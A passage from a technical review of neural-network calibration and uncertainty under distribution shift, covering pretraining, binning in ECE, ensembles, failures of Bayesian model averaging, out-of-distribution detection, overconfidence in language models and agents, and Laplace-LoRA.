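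Pretraining usually helped under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from random weights, whatever the recalibration method. In Su and colleagues' study, pretraining on ImageNet reduced the gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes from 0.192 to 0.128. The pretrained network's accuracy fell about as much as that of the network without pretraining, but its confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. It could also tell unseen subtypes apart by their features, ranking 75% of random pairs correctly. Learning to distinguish 1,000 classes in pretraining may have given it features that separate similar subtypes, such as breeds of dog.

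The benefit may depend on how closely the pretraining resembles the task. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the opposite of Minderer and colleagues' result on photographs. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted one of the sets, photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from the training, especially pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, rather than from the architecture. Consistent with this view, Su and colleagues' ConvNeXt, trained from random weights, was overconfident even on seen subtypes.

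Satellite images provide a harder test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs and one random baseline. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table gives average ECE on four classification datasets, with cloud at the third of five strengths.

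| Pretraining | Clear images | Cloud | Cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The networks pretrained on satellite images, the same kind as in the task, were more overconfident than the others under all three kinds of corruption. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that these networks' features change too little when an image is corrupted, which gives the classifier little sign that anything is wrong. The similarity between the features of clean and corrupted images was about 0.82 for the satellite networks and 0.61 for the others, where 1 means that the arrangement of the features is unchanged.

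This explanation is tentative because the two groups also differ in architecture and size, and training on photographs often includes blurred and recoloured copies, which would prepare a network for this test. One satellite network, Panopticon, had features that changed little but was the least overconfident. Unlike Roschewitz and colleagues, Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune the networks, so their results do not show that foundation models in general are poorly calibrated under shift.

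How networks ranked in calibration on clear images was almost useless for predicting how they ranked under cloud. The rank correlation between ECE on clear images and ECE under the same level of cloud was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs of networks kept their order. The satellite networks and the others were so close in calibration on clear images that small differences could reverse their order, whereas the families Minderer and colleagues compared differed widely. This may explain why the two results appear to conflict.

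Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A kernel that fades with distance might have avoided this trade-off. They first tried one, the Matérn kernel, but its fits were unstable, so they switched to a linear kernel, which has the limits described in the previous section.

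### The number of bins and the choice of score

Part of the disagreement between studies could come from ECE itself. Its value depends on how many bins the researcher uses, and the error this introduces differs between accurate and inaccurate networks. Minderer and colleagues derive the size of the effect for the squared gap in a bin with n images. Let A be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let C be the confidence. Then sampling noise adds, on average,

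(Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[C, A]) / n

If a perfectly calibrated network gives all 25 images in a bin a confidence of 0.8, the variance of the bin's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 25 = 0.0064, so the bin will typically show a false gap of about 0.08 between confidence and accuracy. At a confidence of 0.95, the false gap is about 0.04. Using many small bins therefore makes accurate networks look better calibrated than inaccurate ones. Using a few large bins hides real calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. In one comparison of BiT networks, Minderer and colleagues could make ECE rise or fall with accuracy by changing the number of bins.

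The choice of bins matters for ECE differences of about 0.01, but not for the largest effects above. When Su and colleagues recalculated their results with the same number of predictions in each bin, the increases in ECE on unseen subtypes changed by at most 0.007. The Brier score and NLL, which don't use bins, also got worse for every network.

A proper score can also reverse a ranking, because it takes account of more than calibration. Ovadia and colleagues use a standard decomposition:

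Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is. Resolution is higher when the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The earlier classifier that answered "ill, 0.5" for every patient has a reliability of zero, which is perfect, and a resolution of zero, which is the worst possible.

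On corrupted ImageNet images, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower median ECE than the single network (0.043 against 0.102) but a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). Its predictions were better calibrated but probably less informative. The ensemble was better on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.667. On the advertisements, most of the increase in the Brier score under shift came from worsening reliability.

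### Ensembles and larger single networks

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble's advantage might come from size alone, since an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one of its members. They doubled the number of filters in every layer of a single network trained on CIFAR-10. The wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption.

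This is evidence against the explanation, but it is not conclusive. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, whereas an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many. Minderer and colleagues found that larger networks were better calibrated under strong corruption in most of the families they studied, which suggests that size can help. Neither study compared an ensemble with a single network of the same total size. Ovadia and colleagues also found that five members gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, so the fair comparison is with a network about five times as large as one member.

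Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks drawn at random from those they had already trained. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members under shift, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Based on a separate test, they attributed the foundation models' advantage to pretraining rather than size.

Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave lower calibration error under shift than applying it to the average. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks tends to make the ensemble underconfident on familiar data. A temperature fitted afterwards would correct this by raising confidence everywhere, including on shifted data, as in the last row of the earlier example. Adding texture images to the calibration data had helped single networks but often made ensembles worse.

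An ensemble helps less if its members are too similar. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five linear classifiers trained on the same frozen features. This only partly reduced the overconfidence under moderate cloud, and for Prithvi, one of the satellite networks, it increased the ECE by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. The classifiers could use the features differently, but if cloud had made a forest's features resemble a lake's, all five would tend to make the same mistake.

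## When Bayesian averaging fails under shift

Most of the Bayesian methods in the previous section only roughly approximate the posterior, which might explain their failures. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate sampler they could use, on an image network. HMC beat the usual alternatives on images like those in the training set, but did no better than a single ordinary network on corrupted images.

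### Accurate sampling and corrupted images

The network had 20 layers and was trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. HMC took about 70,000 small steps to sample each new set of weights. Drawing 720 sets on 512 of Google's TPU processors took as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the data. The sampler may still have missed parts of the posterior, but its separate runs made similar predictions, and about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence test.

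In the table, a method's distance from HMC is half the sum of the absolute differences between its class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over corrupted images. The deep ensemble has 50 members.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.133 (between runs) |
| Langevin sampling, small batches | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.214 |
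| The same with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.334 |

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that doing well on corrupted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. The table only partly supports this. The cyclical sampler is closer to HMC than plain Langevin sampling and less robust. But variational inference and the single network are farther from HMC than Langevin sampling and also less robust.

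The average also hides large differences between corruptions. On the most strongly pixelated images, HMC was right 44% of the time and a single network 69%.

### A pixel that is always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. The X-ray classifier described earlier has such weights, because 100 corner pixels are 0 in every training image. In training, each corner pixel's weight is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the probability of the labels, and its posterior equals its prior. A point estimate with an L2 penalty instead sets the weight to zero, the peak of the prior.

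Suppose that the prior variance of each weight is α², and that a new hospital's images have values v₁, …, v₁₀₀ in the corner. The logit gains Σ vᵢwᵢ, whose variance over the posterior is

α² Σ vᵢ²

A white marker that sets all 100 pixels to 1 adds a variance of 1 when α² = 1/100, a value that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used. For a patient with a logit of 0.5, the averaging formula then lowers the confidence from 0.62 to 0.60, while the marker has no effect on the point estimate.

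The predicted class stays the same because the added term has a mean of zero. Random corner weights therefore reduce confidence but not accuracy in a classifier that is linear in its weights. The paper makes the same exception for linear models and Gaussian process regression.

In a ReLU network, the positive and negative errors do not cancel. If a hidden unit's sum is z on a clean image and the corner adds normal noise with standard deviation s, the unit's average output is

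E[max(0, z + noise)] = zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s)

One of the paper's tests adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every pixel of a handwritten digit. With 100 pixels that were always black in training, s² is about 100 × 9/100 = 9. A unit with z = −1 outputs 0 on the clean digit but 0.76 on average on the noisy one. Later layers receive this extra output along with the signal from the digit, and averaging over more sampled networks does not remove it.

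Individual samples lose the most accuracy. In a similar experiment by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, a single network sampled by HMC classified about 20% of such noisy digits correctly, while a network trained in the ordinary way classified nearly 60% correctly. On clean digits, averaging makes up for the weakness of individual samples.

Pixels need not be black to cause this problem. For two neighbouring pixels,

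w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

If the pixels are equal in every training image, the last term is always zero, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that random difference affects the prediction. The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training. In a convolutional network, it happens whenever such a sum is constant over all the small patches that a filter covers.

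This explains why the Bayesian networks coped much better with shifted or rotated images than with noisy ones. Noise breaks such relations between pixels, whereas shifting or rotating an image tends to preserve them. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to images of digits only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the Bayesian average lost accuracy but the point estimate did not. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

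Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average point estimates, each with unused weights near zero. The results for variational inference are harder to explain. The ELBO is highest when a weight that never affects the training labels keeps its prior distribution, so a fully trained variational network should have the same problem. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, however, the best setting started each weight with a variance of 0.01, while the prior variance was 0.2, and 300 passes through the data may have been too few to close the gap.

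### A prior matched to the training inputs

If the prior causes the damage, a different prior might repair it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one for the first layer's weights:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. A direction in which the inputs never vary gets a prior variance of ε. With ε = 0.0001, the noise on the 100 black pixels would add 0.09 instead of 9 to the variance of a hidden unit's sum. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

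The new prior improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it made the Bayesian average competitive with a deep ensemble. But the average still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on digits, the new prior helped little until the researchers added a second prior that restricts the sum of each filter's weights.

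The matched prior also doesn't protect against shortcuts. In one test, ten pixels revealed the label in every training image but not in the test images. The Bayesian average classified 64.3% of the test images correctly with the standard prior and 64.4% with the matched one, compared with 48.6% for a single convolutional network and 73.0% for a deep ensemble. The shortcut pixels vary a lot across the training images, so the matched prior allows their weights to be large.

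A small training set causes the same problem even without a change of distribution, because many sums of pixels are constant across a few images by chance. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy, while a point estimate reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

### Cold posteriors

Another possible remedy is to sharpen the posterior by raising it to a power:

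p_T(θ|D) ∝ (p(D|θ) p(θ))^(1/T)

T is called the temperature. It acts on the distribution over weights and is unrelated to temperature scaling of logits. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a posterior with T below 1 is called "cold". For the weight of a black pixel, cooling multiplies the variance by T. At T = 0.01, the noise in the hidden unit above would have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3.

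Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that T = 0.001 closed the gap to ordinary training on noisy digits. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested a wider range of corruptions and found that T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but worsened results on brightened and striped digits. It made no significant difference on average across all the digit corruptions.

The older dispute concerns familiar data. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks needed cold posteriors to match ordinary training. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the Wenzel team's code on CIFAR-10 and found that the effect depended on data augmentation. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. Augmentation gives the network more images to learn from than the posterior formula counts, so some sharpening of the posterior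 is reasonable.

Augmentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures were associated with higher scores when Bayesian networks learned to play simple video games. Cooling can also correct errors introduced by approximate methods. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that, with normal distributions, a suitable cold temperature can recover the exact posterior's predictions.

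In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of 0.9, treating them as independent gives a prediction based on their sum only a tenth of its true variance. It gives a prediction based on their difference too much variance, 0.38 rather than 0.2. Cooling to T = 0.53 corrects the second prediction but makes the first even more overconfident, so no single temperature suits every input.

*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) proves that in a simple linear network, the best variational approximation stops depending on the training data once the hidden layer is wide enough, and its predictions return to the prior. The paper studies a form of cooling that gives the data more weight by sharpening only the likelihood, p(D|θ). This form could not help with pixels that are black in every training image, because the likelihood does not depend on the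 weights attached to them.

### The prior over functions

These results all concern accuracy on images that still have a right answer. Bayesian averaging is also supposed to be more uncertain when an input is unfamiliar. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that Bayes' rule does not guarantee this. It happens only if the plausible networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which depends on the functions that the prior allows.

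In an extreme case, the prior allows only two functions, which differ at every input. A few observations are enough to identify the right one, and the posterior is then certain at every input, however far from the data. Neural networks can represent far more functions, but that alone does not ensure that the functions that fit the data will disagree far from it.

To separate the effect of the prior from errors in sampling, Henning and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks. With suitably scaled normal priors, such a network is exactly a Gaussian process, and its kernel depends on the activation function. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without constant terms, the kernel is, up to a scale factor,

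k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The correlation between function values depends only on this angle, and the prior variance is ‖x‖². The table compares it with the RBF kernel after one noise-free observation at (1, 0).

| New input | Distance from the observation | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
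| (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| (10, 0) | 9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 1.00 | 90 |

With the RBF kernel, the variance starts at the same value everywhere and falls only near data, so it roughly indicates where the training inputs lie. With the ReLU kernel, the GP has zero variance at an input nine units from the observation because both lie in the same direction from the origin. Complete networks are less extreme because constant terms make these zero variances positive, but their variance still depends on direction and distance from the origin as well as on the data.

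Henning and colleagues also sampled finite networks with HMC and found that the networks' uncertainty resembled that of infinite-width networks, even at moderate widths. Their experiments used two-dimensional regression problems, where exact calculations are possible, so they do not show how large the effect is for images. The argument also suggests that choosing a prior over weights that imitates a GP with a better kernel could remedy the problem.

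In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on two clusters of points, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). A GP with an RBF kernel was uncertain far from both clusters. A Bayesian neural network sampled with HMC and a network with Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, and remained confident in much of the empty space beyond the clusters.

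They repeated the test with a handwritten 0, x⁰, and a handwritten 1, x¹, using the images

t x¹ + (1 − t) x⁰

for t between −1 and 2. Near t = 0.5 the two digits overlap, and every method was uncertain. Outside the range from 0 to 1, the formula exaggerates one digit and subtracts the other. Only the GP became uncertain there. Some of the networks' confidence may be justified, since an image with t = 1.1 is still plainly a 1, but that excuse weakens as t approaches 2. Dropout did detect the digits 2 to 9, which were also missing from training, so its success depends on the kind of unfamiliar input.

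### Accuracy against warning

A prior that keeps predictions steady on unfamiliar inputs can also remove the warning that those inputs are unfamiliar. In the X-ray example, the standard prior adds a variance of 1 to the logit when the white marker appears, and the matched prior removes most of that variance. This protects the diagnosis if the marker is irrelevant, but the added variance was also the sign that would have told the doctor the image was unusual.

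D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that a trade-off between generalising and detecting unfamiliar inputs might make Bayesian networks undesirable as detectors. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues say the two aims need not conflict, since deep ensembles do better than single networks at both. They add that a method that estimates uncertainty well should still classify an image that is slightly noisy but easy to recognise.

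*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes the opposite approach to the matched prior. It addresses the same problem, that when an input feature hardly varies in training, the data cannot separate its effect from a constant. Its method, VIDS, uses a prior that depends on the test input and becomes more uncertain when that input is far from the training data. The paper reports that VIDS has better accuracy and calibration under covariate shift than existing methods.

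### Known labels and foreign inputs

Even an exact posterior over a classifier's weights describes only the relation between inputs and known labels, p(y|x). Whether an input is unlike the training data depends on p(x), the distribution of the inputs themselves. If every plausible network extends the same trend to a patient unlike any in the training data, they may all give her a 0.99 probability of survival, and no measure of their disagreement will identify her as unusual. Henning and colleagues add that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution input, so what counts as a good detector depends on the definition chosen.

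Results on clinical records fit this concern. In the study of intensive-care patients described earlier, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà found that almost all the uncertainty methods they tried, including Bayesian ones, failed to identify the missing groups of patients convincingly. These records are tables of measurements, and methods that work on photographs may suit them less well.

HMC does somewhat better with images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared its confidence on CIFAR-10 images with its confidence on images from other datasets. The table gives the percentage of random pairs in which the image from the other dataset got the higher uncertainty. The last method in the table measures distance from the training data in the network's features.

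| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| HMC | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Distance between features (Mahalanobis) | 88.2 | 99.1 |

The most accurate sampling improved only slightly on an ensemble for CIFAR-100, and a method that uses the inputs' features directly beat both. The advantage of averaging may be larger when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian detection scores with four deterministic ones, using at most 5,000 training images of digits or CIFAR-10 objects. The Bayesian scores did better than the corresponding deterministic ones. This does not contradict HMC's poor accuracy with 50 digits, because a network can classify poorly and still be less confident on foreign images than on familiar ones.

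### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

Methods that rely on disagreement between networks face a further problem with large models. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a simple arithmetic example. Suppose that half of all trained networks give "cow" a probability of 0.99 for a cow on sand, and the other half give it 0.01. Suppose also that each member of a larger ensemble averages the predictions of M randomly chosen networks.

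| Networks per group, M | Average probability of "cow" | Mutual information between groups, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

As M grows, every group approaches the same average, so the groups stop disagreeing. The uncertainty has only moved inside the groups:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

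The averaged confidence is still 0.5, so a user who looks at confidence gets the same warning as before. A user who measures epistemic uncertainty by comparing groups would attribute the 0.5 to randomness in the outcome rather than to epistemic uncertainty.

Kirsch grouped 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in this way. As the groups grew, they disagreed far less about images of house numbers and slowly got worse at distinguishing them from familiar images.

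Kirsch suggests that a single wide network behaves like one of these groups, because each layer averages over many units. In experiments on handwritten digits, the predictions of wider networks differed less from one another, while accuracy stayed the same. Kirsch also cites a 2024 preprint by Fellaji and Pennerath, who observed the effect in simple networks without explaining it. In theory, under suitable starting conditions, ordinary training of infinitely wide networks leads to the same function from every random start, so all members of an ensemble would make the same predictions. Kirsch calls the connection between this theory and the averaging inside real networks speculative, and accepts that other explanations are possible.

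Less disagreement does not always mean worse detection. As the digit networks grew wider, they became slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing, even though the gap in average uncertainty between the two narrowed. Detection depends on the order of the scores, so it can improve while all of them shrink. But a fixed threshold can stop working when the scores shrink. If a developer flags inputs with mutual information above 0.2 and then switches to a wider network, that threshold may flag almost nothing.

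Some of the lost disagreement can be recovered. Kirsch split large networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, into smaller sub-models and compared their predictions. The sub-models showed disagreement that the full networks' outputs had hidden, which supports the idea that wide networks average over different predictions internally.

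## Confidence and shift in large language models

Su and colleagues knew which breeds and species were missing from their networks' training data because they had held them back. Nobody can be as sure what is missing from the training data of a large language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from text that covers much of the public web.

The 2024 survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* considers it nearly impossible to define an OOD input for these models in general, because their training corpora are too large for anyone to know exactly what is missing. A definition is easier for a specific application, where an input can count as OOD if it is irrelevant to the task. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem with a toy experiment. Its model was trained only on cleanly spelled stories generated by GPT-4, so stories with typing errors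 should be new to it.

With larger models, researchers look for shift where the training data are likely to be thin or out of date. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new dialects, new laws, new software tools and very long inputs as examples. These are different types of shift. A question has the same right answer in a rare language as in English, so the change of language is close to pure covariate shift. After an election, the question of who holds an office has the same wording but a new right answer. This is concept shift, and more text from before the election would not help.

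### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) divides measures of a language model's confidence into three groups: token probabilities, agreement among several answers, and confidence the model states in words.

At each step, the model applies softmax to one logit per token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a probability. If a multiple-choice question calls for a single letter, the probability of the chosen letter is the same kind of number as an image classifier's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because many wordings share one meaning. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.2 and "The capital is Paris" 0.1. The probability of the answer is the sum of these, 0.8, although no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

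Sampling estimates the total probability that a language model assigns to all wordings of an answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 40 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.06. This is comparable to a classifier's confidence because it estimates the probability of one class of answers. It is not comparable to agreement within an ensemble, because all 50 answers come from one set of weights. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, nearly every sample will repeat it.

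A stated confidence, such as "90%", is itself generated text and may not match either of the other two measures. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Other studies have ranked the three measures differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

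### The effect of post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, first on example answers (instruction tuning) and often then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. Papers that say post-training harms calibration usually cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it and adds that the harm occurs even when accuracy improves.

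GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the two models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models should be calibrated. Suppose that on some questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the average loss per question by

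0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

Training on the usual loss should find such an easy improvement, but only if the network can predict, before the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer requires a long calculation. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead of minimising this loss, so this argument is no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

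Over 650 evaluations tested these predictions on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the one tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one trained further on people's preferences. Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on maths, because the most common answer was almost always right but was often only a weak plurality of the samples.

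Besides training, the chat format may contribute to overconfidence in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested these models only in that format, so its contribution is unknown. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* cites evidence that the format matters, because tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from the user. Post-training also need not worsen calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own token probabilities as the reward and reports better calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions.

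### Rare languages and new tasks

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument covers only questions like those in the training text. Unfamiliar questions also tend to be harder, and difficulty alone affects calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found the most overconfidence on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest.

Translated exams change the language but keep the questions the same. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports four sets of results on one such exam, MMMLU. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 to 0.30 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.27 to 0.39 for languages with little. Instruction tuning may widen this gap. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), tuning on widely used languages made models much more confident in rare ones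 but barely more accurate. Label smoothing reduced this mismatch without extra data in the rare languages.

The wording of answers shows a similar pattern. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o phrased answers with strong certainty, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, even though Mandarin is widely spoken.

Developers who recalibrate a model may have to use data from languages other than the one it will be used in. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this on maths problems, using one group of languages for calibration and another for testing. The average calibration error was 0.14 with token probabilities and 0.08 with a method based on agreement between answers.

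Calibration also gets much worse when the task changes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sampled a model's answers and averaged the confidence it stated in those that matched the most common answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.176 on tasks from the training distribution and 0.305 on others. Fine-tuning for calibration lowered these figures to 0.097 and 0.182, so the model was still slightly worse calibrated on new tasks than it had been on familiar ones before fine-tuning.

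### Events after the training cutoff

Future events are the cleanest test of new facts, since no training set can contain their outcomes. KalshiBench, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), uses prediction-market questions that were settled only after a model's training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding that frontier models were overconfident on 300 questions from this market. Most of the models also scored worse than a forecast that gives every question the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, as its probability.

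*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports much more favourable results. On 1,367 events, strong models typically had an ECE of 0.05 or less and weaker ones between 0.06 and 0.2. The best models' Brier scores were similar to the market's. Access to recent news may account for part of the disagreement. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* also cites studies in which models without a search tool forecast little better than chance, while systems that retrieved documents were nearly as well calibrated as human crowds.

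### Longer tasks

The largest gaps between confidence and success come from agents, language models that carry out many steps with tools such as a web browser. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents stated an average confidence of 77% halfway through their tasks but succeeded at only 31% of them. The ECE was 0.463, almost equal to the difference between these two figures, so the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks.

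Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.95 completes all 20 only 36% of the time, so it could be well calibrated at every step and still badly overestimate its chance of finishing. However, these studies don't separate length from difficulty, and they are better evidence of overconfidence on hard tasks than of an effect of shift.

How an agent is asked for its confidence also affects its calibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. Estimates made before starting a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made in a review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant.

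### A Laplace approximation for adapters

Sampling from the posterior over billions of weights is impractical, but many developers fine-tune only a small addition to a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, called an adapter:

h = W₀a + BAa

Here a is a layer's input and h is its output. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and A and B have rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

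Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to such adapters in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Only the adapters' weights, about 6 million in total, get a normal distribution. The adapters are in the output layer and in the attention layers' query and value matrices. The method, Laplace-LoRA, uses a Kronecker factorisation for each A and B. One factor would be about as large as W₀, so the method stores a low-rank version of it. It sets the prior variance using the Laplace estimate of p(D), which requires no held-out data. To answer a question, it treats the model as linear in the adapter weights, so it can sample logits instead of whole networks.

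Across six datasets, Laplace-LoRA increased fine-tuning time by 2% to 14% and memory use by 1% to 4%. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science. The ensemble consists of three separately trained adapters.

| Test questions | Accuracy, one adapter | ECE, one adapter | ECE, ensemble | ECE, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
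| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.064 |
| Other school science, easy | 77.7% | 0.158 | 0.134 | 0.062 |
| Other school science, hard | 67.9% | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.088 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.158 |
| Health | 48.3% | 0.342 | 0.310 | 0.179 |
| Law | 37.4% | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.247 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 0.384 | 0.317 | 0.255 |

Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE by about a third on law and engineering and by about half or more on the other subjects, with little change in accuracy. But its ECE on law was still almost four times as high as on OpenBookQA. Treating only the output layer's adapter as uncertain improved calibration very little, which was also true of the last-layer methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested on images.

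### Later methods and a simpler rival

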